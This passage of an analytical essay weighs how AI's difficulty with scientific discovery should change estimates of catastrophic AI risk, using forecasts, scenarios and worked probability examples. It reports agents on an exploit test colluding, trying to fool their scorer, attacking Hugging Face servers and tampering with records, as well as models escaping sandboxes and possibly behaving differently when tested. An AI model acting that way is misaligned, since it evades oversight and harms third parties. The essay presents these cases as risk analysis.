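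However, the obstacle would also slow safety research. Some researchers hope that AI will do much of the alignment work, but an AI that misjudges evidence will also misjudge whether an alignment method works. People would therefore have more time to solve alignment but less help from AI. Boomers would add that people would die because of the delay.

New evidence has already weakened both posts' case for doubting language models. OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on the block problems, even when they were disguised. Four months after the 2024 essay appeared, its author added a note about this result, saying it should make people significantly more confident that language models can reason generally. A reader also found that at least one of the scheduling problems used as evidence against the models seemed to have no solution.

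The 2025 post predicted that models would gain perhaps one more reliable step every so many months, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 needed far more steps than that pace would allow. A computer could check those steps, though, and the post distinguishes reasoning that is easy to verify from reasoning that isn't, and from inventing a new concept. Its prediction of slow progress looks wrong for easily verified reasoning but could still be right for the other two, which matter most for discovery.

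### Starting the search again

Scott Alexander's 2026 post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* addresses people who find the need for a new method reassuring. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten had thought that nobody could predict how long finding a new method would take. The point that most struck this commenter was that AI companies are content to scale for now, but could all start looking for a new method at once if scaling stopped working.

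If a lasting obstacle only postpones the danger until someone finds a breakthrough, the past is a poor guide to how long that search would take. AI began as a field in 1956, and the transformer arrived 61 years later. In the discussion under the 2025 post, one participant mentions, without endorsing, the idea that a breakthrough of similar size might take another 61 years. Another objects that calendar time is the wrong measure, since companies may soon invest as much in a couple of years as everyone has ever invested in AI. If effort doubled every year, each year would involve more work than all the previous years combined.

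But this assumes that investors will keep paying. They have funded chips and researchers because scaling worked, and if it stopped working, many might leave just as the search for a new method was getting started. The companies may also have less effort in reserve than the argument suggests. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten points out that they are in a race and must already be trying every available approach, but agrees that they won't put their full effort into finding a new method until scaling stalls.

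When progress disappoints, forecasters often postpone their predicted dates by only a few years. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives one person's estimates of when AI could fully automate AI research.

| When AI can fully automate AI research | Probability at the start of 2025 | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% |
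| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% |

Half of the probability removed from the years before 2029 went to the next four years. A lasting obstacle would be a much bigger disappointment than one slow year, so it should move the dates further.

Alexander's own forecast allows for a long delay. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he estimates how long AI will take to get from doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs to clearly outclassing the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 50% chance that this will take less than four years and a 25% chance that it will take ten years or more.

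### Computers waiting for a better method

While researchers look for a better method, companies may keep building computers that could run it as soon as it is found. This stock of computing power is called a *compute overhang*.

Suppose a company needs 1,000 chips to run one AI worker as good as a human engineer, and then somebody finds a method that needs only one chip per worker. The effect depends on how many chips the company already has.

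| When somebody finds the method | Chips the company owns | AI workers before | AI workers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long ago | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Now | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 million |
| In ten years, if the stock doubles every two years | 32 million | 32,000 | 32 million |

The number of workers grows a thousandfold whenever the jump happens. But 1,000 engineers could staff an ordinary company, while 32 million would be a larger workforce than most countries have. A delay could therefore make the jump more dangerous, unless companies stop buying chips in the meantime.

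It could also make the method affordable for more people. In mid-2025, another reply under *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost $200,000, and would cost $30,000 five years later. If the price kept falling at that rate, the run would cost about $4,500 after ten years.

Byrnes expects the better method to resemble how the human brain learns. He thinks most human intelligence comes from the cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning system. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, and he thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that it matters how little evolution separates us from chimps. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and nobody yet understands.

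Byrnes thinks AI built on this core would look useless for years and then quickly become superhuman. Language models became useful early because imitating human text quickly gave them roughly the knowledge people already have. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. Few people would pay attention until it could do things language models couldn't. But Byrnes thinks an AI able to learn that much on its own could surpass people with very little extra work.

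He guesses that this last stretch would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is the longest he expects the stretch to last. He says *AI 2027* puts it at millions of person-years. He thinks the leap doesn't need recursive self-improvement, because an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already be good at everything else.

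Byrnes also expects the method to need very little computing power. He guesses that researchers could train such an AI to adult human level in a couple of weeks on something like ten data-centre chips. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then build superintelligence, so government monitoring of the largest data centres would help only slightly. He thinks trying to regulate researchers who publish small experiments is hopeless. Superintelligence might appear during testing, before its makers had released any product.

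His timelines, "probably 5 to 25 years", are longer than those of many doomers, yet he is baffled that anyone could put p(doom) below about 50%. If he is right, the sceptics' argument about language models could be correct without making catastrophe less likely.

The brain shows that some learning method can do things today's AI can't, but it doesn't show that researchers will go from a barely useful version to a superhuman one in a couple of years. The estimate of ten chips rests largely on his own views about what the brain computes.

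### Would the early versions be weak?

In a reply under the essay, Ryan Greenblatt says he expects the first versions of any new method to be weak and expensive. Suppose the finished method needs one chip to match a good engineer, but the first working version needs 1,000. Someone with a large data centre could use that version long before anyone could run the method in a basement, especially if data centres built for language models were idle. He expects someone to automate big parts of AI research on a large cluster of chips more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

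In that case, the overhang would make progress more gradual, because a large stock of chips makes even a bad version of the method worth running. The overhang produces a leap only if the method goes almost directly from not working to working with little compute.

Greenblatt also doubts that researchers can perfect a simple idea quickly. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but it took years of research to get from that core to today's systems. Chess and Go programs also took years to get from decent human play to beating the best players. He estimates from AlphaZero's results that going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. A large company could supply 300 times as many chips almost at once if the first useful version of the new method ran on ten, but it might have to wait years for more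 if that version already filled a data centre.

Another participant argues that because evolution works by small changes, the brain's method probably consists of many innovations, each useful by itself. If there were 20, researchers might have useful AI after finding a few and then need years to find the rest. Someone else objects that evolution had to build the brain gradually, whereas researchers can copy the finished design. Engineers developed the modern steam engine from cruder engines that worked, but somebody copying the modern engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

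Early versions also have to be useful before they can give much warning. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI that learns on the job a hundred times more slowly than a person. An employer would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five or ten, so nobody would hire it. Such an AI could get steadily better at learning for years and be commercially worthless for most of them. This supports Byrnes, but Greenblatt thinks companies would get some use out of an immature method early by combining it with language models or imitation of human work. Byrnes replies that imitation would probably hold a brain-like AI back, though neither has an experiment that settles the question.

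Existing chips may also limit how far a new method can go. *contra yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* argues that brains are already fairly close to the best possible trade-offs. A commenter there expects better software to multiply AI's abilities by ten to a thousand before further gains need slow and expensive changes to hardware. The commenter worries about an improvement of about a hundredfold over 6 to 12 months, which is much slower than a leap within days but still too fast for most legislatures to respond to.

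Greenblatt counts today's heavy investment as evidence against a sudden leap. If weak AI is useful and improves gradually, companies should be spending enormous sums on it long before superintelligence arrives, and they are. The theory of a sudden leap predicts nothing in particular about earlier spending. He thinks the spending favours gradual progress by about two to one. By that estimate, someone who gave a leap a 50% chance should lower it to 33%, and someone who gave it 90% should lower it only to 82%. Byrnes could answer that nearly all the money has gone to the wrong method, so it is weak evidence about how the right one will develop. That answer is stronger if the obstacle is real.

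Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team using fewer than 32 advanced chips will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any richer group has built powerful AI. Byrnes expects a much broader event, which could take up to two years. Greenblatt gives about a 10% chance to a less specific scenario, in which AI suddenly jumps ahead by at least two years of ordinary progress before it can fully automate AI research.

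Those numbers include cases where language models succeed. If AGI arrives before 2035, he thinks there is about a 65% chance that language models will basically have been enough to automate AI research fully. A lasting obstacle would rule out those cases and leave only the other 35%. If his whole 3% fell within that remainder, it would rise to about 9% (3 ÷ 0.35). This is only a rough illustration, because the two estimates cover different periods. Still, evidence for the obstacle should make someone expect superintelligence to arrive later but more suddenly.

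### Who finds the method, and what carries over

Whether the delay is good or bad depends a lot on who finds the missing method.

| | The delay makes people safer | The delay only postpones the danger | The delay makes things worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How somebody finds the method | Slowly, with people directing the research | Companies search hard once scaling stops working | Researchers work out the brain's learning method through small experiments |
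| Who finds it | People whom others can watch and regulate | Probably a large AI company | Possibly a small group that few people have heard of |
| Whether alignment work on language models carries over | Largely, or there is time to replace it | Partly | Very little |

Language models may help people find a better way to build AI, even if they can't find one alone. A commenter on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* expects language models to find a method dramatically better than the transformer, and AI built with that method to find an even better one. If language models stay weak at discovery, this is unlikely to happen without people. But people could choose which ideas to pursue and leave the programming and much of the testing to AI.

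Byrnes expects language models to remain research tools, like Google. His essay used the Riemann hypothesis, then still open, to show that an elegant answer can escape everyone for a very long time. Levent Alpöge has since proved it with Claude in about six weeks. This partly supports Byrnes, because the proof came quickly once somebody found an approach that worked. But Alpöge says Claude far outpaced him near the end, which seems to go beyond what a tool like Google does. If AI can help as much in the search for a new learning method, the companies with the best models and the most chips have a big advantage, and a small unknown group is less likely to find one first.

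Some people who describe the obstacle are also trying to remove it. Zahavy, for example, wants to give AI simulated worlds to act in. Byrnes worries that campaigns against language models could help researchers who want to replace them with something more powerful, because those researchers can say that they dislike language models too.

Alignment work would carry over best if the new method were added to language models, because developers could still use what they had learned about training a model to follow instructions and catching it when it cheats. But another commenter on the 2024 essay thinks that such work helps with agents built from language models but isn't enough, since it doesn't show how to give an agent precise goals that stay stable once it has a lot of freedom.

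If the new method doesn't start by imitating people, much less would carry over. Byrnes expects AI of this kind to be far more prone to scheming and deception than language models. It would also keep learning after its developers had tested it, so it might not know how to do something dangerous during the test but work it out a month later. He thinks researchers should prepare by studying brains now, because the new method may look irrelevant until shortly before it is superhuman.

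A lasting obstacle would most likely postpone the danger and reduce it somewhat. Greenblatt's objections make a sudden leap by a small group look unlikely. If a large company developed the new method, people would probably get some warning and be able to reuse some of what they had learned. But how much the delay reduces the danger depends on what people do during it. If they decide the danger has passed because language models have stalled, they may waste the years in which preparation would have been easiest.

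## Catastrophes that need no new discovery

A delay in reaching superintelligence protects people only from dangers that require it. Other dangers could come from AI that does familiar tasks well, cheaply and in enormous numbers.

Optimists can answer that known attacks have known defences, such as vaccines and backups, and that the survivors of any disaster short of extinction can rebuild. Recovery matters a lot because p(doom) doesn't count disasters that humanity recovers from. This reply is much stronger for some routes to catastrophe than for others.

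| Route | How much it depends on AI making discoveries | Known defences | Could humanity recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weapons, such as an unfamiliar disease or nanotechnology | Heavily | Few at first | Perhaps not |
| Deliberate spread of a known disease | Little | Vaccines, treatment and isolation, all slower than the disease | Almost certainly, though very many people could die |
| Large-scale cyber attack | Little, beyond finding new flaws in software | Finding and fixing the flaws first | Yes, unless it opens the way to something worse |
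| Loss of control over many competent agents | Partly | Isolation, monitoring and switching them off | Yes, unless the agents become too strong to stop |
| Concentration of power | Little, unless it requires a sudden technical lead | Courts, elections and people who refuse orders | Perhaps not |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Little | Taxes, laws and shared ownership | Less easily the longer it goes on |

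AI's difficulty with discovery protects people most from new weapons. One example is nanotechnology, in the sense of machines that build things atom by atom, which Chan and colleagues say very rapid AI progress might bring sooner. An AI would have to propose designs, test them physically and abandon those that fail, and today's agents are bad at the last two steps. Human scientists could direct the work instead, but they would have to want the weapon or fail to notice what they were building.

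A large cyber attack needs much less originality. The attacker has to find a flaw in a program, but can usually tell quickly whether an attack has worked. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 flaws in a company test. The flaws were already public, so the result may overstate the model's ability.

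Defenders can use the same models. Chan and colleagues think digital defences could keep pace with attacks, because both can move at the speed of AI. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, has spent the year using successive versions of Claude to find flaws in the Firefox browser, and he says each round has left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". But he says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results, so Firefox still has flaws to find. And Mozilla is unusually well equipped to fix its software, whereas a small hospital may run an old system for years. Even so, people could probably repair the damage from a very bad cyber attack. Such an attack would add more to p(doom) if it helped AI agents escape or helped someone seize power.

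### Known diseases and new ones

Someone who wants to spread a known disease may need help in the laboratory, but doesn't need AI to come up with a new idea. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a laboratory and the internet. They also gave 77 of these participants, chosen at random, the best models of mid-2025 with the safety filters off. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

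Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show whether AI caused a difference of that size. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have reduced people's chances by about a quarter, or it might have more than doubled them. The people with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

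The participants' difficulties were mainly practical. They had to choose materials from a long list and use equipment nobody had taught them to use, and the models often gave them wrong details. A model that could tell from a photograph what had gone wrong might have helped them more than one that was brilliant at forming hypotheses. AI's weakness at discovery didn't cause these difficulties, so developers could remove them without making AI any better at discovery.

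The trial also studied only beginners, and its models are now well over a year old. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) says almost all the misuse it describes, including the biological cases, involved models less capable than Fable and Mythos. Trained scientists might get much more out of such models than the beginners did.

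Anthropic sets separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of an earlier version of its policy, says a model crosses the known-weapons threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* says the novel-weapons threshold, CB-2, concerns whether a model could give a well-resourced team the extremely specialised expertise it would otherwise need. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

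Difficulty with discovery seems to be part of what keeps AI below the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's November account of an exercise that gave teams 16 hours to work on a scientific problem with Mythos 5.2. Graders thought that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic says the model is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and tends to overrate minor variations on existing work. AI agents have shown similarly poor judgement in ordinary research.

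It is unclear how long this protection will last. Anthropic's conclusion depends heavily on exercises that need human experts, as MCNAIR points out, so the company can't easily repeat them many times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* records that the company revised the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". Zvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the threshold but doubts that these methods will show when a model is about to cross it.

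For known diseases, the optimists' reply is a better reason to lower p(doom) than to expect few deaths. Defences only help if they are in use when someone attacks, and sometimes they aren't. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse. A released disease would also spread by itself, while health workers would have to vaccinate people one at a time, which is why Chan and colleagues expect defence to lag behind attack in biology. But Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to a half of its people. An attack with a known disease could be the worst event in history and still be very unlikely to end humanity.

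### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

The strongest evidence about losing control of many agents is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. It began when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, without internet access, on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can break into software. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents rarely gave up.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and looked for ways to trick the program that would score their work. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents active in the group while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly took part. Agents recognised that this was unethical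 and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI says the agents didn't affect its products or customer data.

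The damage was small, but the agents had a lot of time. Contrary to Singal's account, OpenAI says its own monitoring raised the alarm on July 19 and that it then informed Hugging Face. Even on OpenAI's account, the agents had been communicating for eleven days by then. An OpenAI team had also seen agents exchanging messages in late May, but the people who led the response to a related problem in early July didn't grasp how significant those messages were.

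In this case, poor scientific reasoning made AI more dangerous. The agents had concluded from the test's published paper that the scorer would check how they got each answer, but OpenAI's version didn't. Because of this mistake, many agents that had found the right answer days earlier kept attacking Hugging Face, and they got no extra marks for it. If they had discovered their mistake, many of them would have had little reason to continue.

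The agents made up for some of their individual limits by working together. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, even with much more time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. The agents did find previously unknown security flaws, but these are much more modest discoveries than a new scientific theory.

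It is harder to say what such agents would do with more at stake. They were trying to pass a test, and when they tampered with records of their actions, the reasoning the investigators saw was about fooling the scorer rather than people. The six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices did not cover whether the agents would have done something much worse. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

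Optimists can point out that the defences already existed. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards, and the contents page of its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack. Training seems to help too. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (the software meant to confine them) and gave them tasks they mostly couldn't finish without escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security.

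That is a big improvement, but if a company gave tasks like these to 20,000 agents, 3.1% would be about 620 agents. One agent that finds a way out can also tell the others, as happened at OpenAI. Mythos 5.2 also suspected it was in a test more often than any other recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect how it behaves when it suspects a test.

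People could recover from many escapes like the one in July. Planned Obsolescence, the blog where Cotra discusses the investigation, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That seems too pessimistic if the next agents are only slightly more capable. For the loss of control to become permanent, the agents would have to keep running while governments and companies tried to shut them down. New weapons or strategies would help them do that, so AI's difficulty with discovery makes permanent loss of control less likely. But the agents could do it with less originality if people had already put them in charge of the computers, factories and armed forces they needed.

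### Power that nobody can take back

An ordinary dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to collect taxes and police to make arrests. If enough of them refuse, the dictator falls. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could reduce how much human cooperation anyone needs to seize or keep power. The AI would have to do these jobs well enough and obey, but it wouldn't have to discover anything.

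Replacing officials, soldiers and workers with AI weakens the usual defences against a ruler who abuses power. A court can rule against a president, but somebody has to enforce the ruling. A general strike works because the country needs the strikers. Even if AI did these jobs badly at first, a ruler might prefer it because it would always obey, while competent officers might refuse.

AI's difficulty with discovery offers more protection against plans that depend on superior technology. Chan and colleagues think that rapid AI progress could turn a state's modest military lead into a decisive one, and that fear of this might lead rivals to attack first. If AI is bad at discovery, rivals will have more time to catch up, and the spread of AI to many countries and companies could preserve some balance of power. But a balance between governments does little for citizens whose own government no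 longer needs them.

So far this is mainly an argument about incentives, since no government has replaced its army or civil service with AI. Past dictatorships also ended for reasons that AI wouldn't remove, such as quarrels over succession. Permanent rule by a few people would still count as an existential catastrophe, because everyone else would lose power over the future. Estimates of the chance of an AI takeover, such as Christiano's, don't include this risk.

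People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that ordinary incentives could erode human influence over society until the loss became an existential catastrophe, even without any single transformative advance in AI.

Suppose a city council asks an AI to draft its budget, because the AI's drafts are cheaper and contain fewer mistakes. After ten years, no councillor or official knows the finances well enough to find a mistake, so the council approves whatever the AI proposes. Businesses do the same with their investments and newspapers with their articles. Each decision is sensible, and anyone who refuses to use AI falls behind competitors who use it. Meanwhile, people earn less because AI does more of the work, so companies and governments have less reason to care what people want.

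*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as unintentional and involving many AI systems. In the scenario it models, people lose their jobs and then can't afford basic necessities. Because no single system causes the harm, much of the response would, according to the paper, involve managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

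The optimists' reply is strongest for the early stages, when voters still have all their political power, governments know how to tax profits and share the money, and a slow change gives them time to do it. But voters would need political influence to make these corrections, and they would be losing it as the change continued. Some governments that live on oil money have found it easy to ignore their citizens. Norway's has not, probably in part because the country was already a well-established democracy when it found oil. If AI wealth has a similar effect, people will be much safer if they secure a share of it before they need it.

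AI's difficulty with discovery might protect people here too, because such scenarios usually assume that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two of them, finds that both assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stayed bad at discovery, employers would still need people to choose research questions and interpret unclear results, but most jobs involve little of this work. A few million researchers could keep their bargaining power while clerks, drivers and programmers lost theirs. And the council in the example only needs an AI that is good at budgets.

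Nobody has measured how fast this loss of influence is happening or shown that it would become irreversible. This route to catastrophe is the least tested, but a lack of original ideas would do less to prevent it than any of the others.

### Which part of p(doom) would fall

The discovery obstacle should lower the part of p(doom) that comes from new weapons, from agents that must outwit governments determined to stop them, and from states that gain a sudden technical lead. It barely lowers the part that comes from people giving competent AI too much control, whether a ruler does this deliberately or everyone does it a little at a time. Most of the danger from known diseases and cyber attacks also remains, but that danger is mainly to people's lives rather than to humanity's long-term future.

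Two people with the same p(doom) could reasonably respond very differently to AI's difficulty with discovery. If AI proves bad at inventing things, someone who mainly fears that a superintelligence will invent an unstoppable weapon should become noticeably less worried, while someone who expects people to hand power to AI voluntarily should hardly change their estimate.

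## How far the probability should move

Someone who sees an AI agent fail a test of discovery may feel a little safer. To work out how much safer she should feel, she has to put numbers on a few of her beliefs. Nobody has measured these numbers, so the ones below are illustrative, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

### A worked example

Let *L* be the claim that the obstacle lasts, meaning that AI is still bad at discovery in 2040. Let "doom" mean that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. She gives *L* a 30% chance. If *L* is true, she puts the chance of doom at 6%, since people could still lose control to AI that isn't good at discovery, or somebody could find a better method after 2040. If *L* is false, she puts it at 20%. Her p(doom) is the average of these two risks, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is:

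0.3 × 0.06 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.158, or 15.8%.

Next she needs to know how well the test distinguishes the two cases. Suppose today's AI would fail it 18 times in 19 if *L* is true and 9 times in 19 if *L* is false. Failure is common even if *L* is false, because an AI can be bad at discovery now and good at it in five years. A failure is therefore only twice as probable if *L* is true than if it is false, while a success is ten times as probable if *L* is false (10 in 19 against 1 in 19).

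These ratios are easiest to apply to odds, and her 30% is odds of 3 to 7. A failure doubles the odds on *L*, and a success divides them by ten.

| | Odds on *L* | Probability of *L* | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 3 to 7 | 3/10 = 30% | 0.300 × 0.06 + 0.700 × 0.20 = 15.8% |
| The AI fails | 6 to 7 | 6/13 = 46.2% | 0.462 × 0.06 + 0.538 × 0.20 = 13.5% |
| The AI succeeds | 3 to 70 | 3/73 = 4.1% | 0.041 × 0.06 + 0.959 × 0.20 = 19.4% |

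A failure should therefore lower her p(doom) by 2.3 points, and a success should raise it by 3.6.

The calculation assumes that the test bears on doom only through *L*, so that if she already knew whether the obstacle would last, the result would not change her estimate of the danger. This assumption doesn't always hold. If an agent fails because it invented its data and lied about it, the failure is evidence both that AI is bad at discovery and that training produces dishonest AI. She would have to raise both the 6% and the 20%, and might end up more worried than before.

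### How much comfort a failure can give

However many tests AI fails, her p(doom) can't fall below 6% unless she also changes her mind about what happens if *L* is true. Most of the remaining risk comes from things that discovery tests don't measure.

Several failures also count for less if they aren't independent. Three independent failures would multiply her odds on *L* by eight and bring her p(doom) down to 9.2%. But if three teams test the same model, or models trained in much the same way, the second and third failures add less evidence than the first. The same is true of successes. A hundred proofs from one system, all checked in Lean, are much weaker evidence about chemistry than a hundred independent successes would be.

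Anyone who would think catastrophe less likely if the AI failed must also think it more likely if the AI succeeded. Before the test, she thinks the AI has about a 62% chance of failing. If she weights her two possible new estimates by the chance of each result, they average 15.8%, the same as her starting estimate. The average has to match because if she expected to feel safer whatever happened, she should feel safer already.

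Suppose a confident sceptic gives *L* a 90% chance but agrees with her about everything else. His p(doom) is 7.4%. Another failure should lower it only to 6.7%, because he already expected one, but a single success should nearly double it, to 13.4%.

Even the direction depends on the two conditional risks. Suppose she decides that a late breakthrough would be more dangerous than an early one, perhaps because there would be far more computers waiting to run it, and raises the chance of doom if *L* is true from 6% to 25%. Her p(doom) before the test is then

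0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 21.5%,

and after a failure it is

0.462 × 0.25 + 0.538 × 0.20 = 22.3%.

So the same failed test makes her slightly more worried. Two people can agree on what an experiment found and what it implies about AI's abilities, and still move their p(doom) in opposite directions.

The evidence is mixed. AI has made important discoveries in mathematics, but agents doing open-ended research still misjudge their results. If she thinks the discoveries are twice as probable when *L* is false, and the agents' mistakes are twice as probable when *L* is true, the two cancel out and her probability is back at 15.8%. She could reasonably weigh them differently, but only quite lopsided ratios would move her probability more than a few points.

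### Naming the evidence in advance

In a 2023 forum discussion about which single experiment would bring someone's p(doom) below 1%, one participant couldn't think of any. He thought an experiment could provide enough evidence only if a good result was absurdly unlikely or the experiment was itself very dangerous. Another commenter said that if AI became able to write non-trivial scientific papers in physics and mathematics, and six months passed without everyone dying, he would be convinced that p(doom) was below 1% and that something was deeply wrong with his picture of the world.

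People rarely commit themselves like this, and doing so exposed his reasoning to criticism. Someone replied that his range of doom scenarios was far too narrow, because surviving for six months rules out only the fastest ones.

The arithmetic supports the critic. Suppose the commenter started at 50%. To get down to 1%, he has to think humanity was 99 times as likely to survive those six months if it is safe as if it is doomed. That means a doomed world would have only about a 1% chance of lasting six months. If he raised that chance to even 10%, to allow for slower disasters, his p(doom) would fall only to about 9%.

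He answered that AI wouldn't need to be superhuman to speed up progress. If a mediocre but correct paper cost $50 of computing instead of $10,000 of a graduate student's salary, he said, progress would be 200 times as fast. But this is true only if the cost of writing papers is the main thing holding science back. If researchers also had to wait for experiments, progress would speed up much less. Another participant complained that the word "non-trivial" made the prediction too vague.

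The commenter's condition has probably been met, at least for mathematics, so by his own rule he should now be very calm. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, and more than six months later people are still here.

A less drastic version of his idea is sound. In the worked example, a successful test raises p(doom) to 19.4%. Suppose that if *L* is false, a fifth of the catastrophe risk falls within six months of that success. Surviving the six months then reduces the risk in that case from 20% to 16.7%, because 0.16/(0.16 + 0.80) = 0.167. Her overall p(doom) falls to about 16.2%, only slightly above where it was before the test, because the success makes powerful AI more likely while the survival makes it look a little less deadly.

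### What experts believe

Experts' estimates differ by far more than any of these adjustments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. It also cites a large survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

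Field surveyed 111 people, most of them academics, and their answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, that future AI would have no goals of its own and that people could always switch it off. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Someone could consistently believe both that AI will have goals and that people will be able to switch it off, but few respondents seem to have mixed beliefs from the two clusters much.

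| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% |

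The last statement is close to a question about *L*, because the survey defined AGI as AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. Most respondents either doubted that existing methods would produce AGI or weren't sure. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. So the most worried group was also the most confident in existing methods, as one would expect if belief in the obstacle lowers p(doom).

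However, the survey included only about ten safety researchers. Only a tenth of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and people interested in the subject were presumably more likely to reply. The answers also predate AI's mathematical successes of 2026, so the 27% may be well out of date.

Field also found that 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried respondents knew the least about such ideas, and Field concludes that explaining them clearly would help. It might, but people who think a risk is silly have little reason to read about it, so their ignorance may be a result of their view as well as a cause.

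Forecasting skill hasn't settled who is right either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts on particular risks disagreed sharply about the main dangers to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well overall on the 38 shorter-term questions that had answers three years later. This removes one reason for preferring either group's p(doom), but it doesn't show that either group can predict events in 2100 well.

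### Why arguing changes so little

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study the institute ran in the spring of 2023 to find out what would change people's minds. The researchers brought together 22 experts and good general forecasters who disagreed about the risk AI poses over the next century. They divided the participants into a concerned camp and a sceptical one, and had them look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their conclusions.

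Participants then did much the same exercise as in the worked example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the study's data and code, includes each person's forecasts conditional on the answer to each crux. A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important. If someone says an answer would double her p(doom) but gives that answer a 1% chance, she shouldn't expect the question to change her mind. The discovery test in the example would move p(doom) by about 2.8 points on average, counting falls and rises alike.

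Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, say that the collaboration required months of structured interaction and still produced little convergence. They instead used several language models to break down the arguments that guests had made on the Lex Fridman podcast. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values.

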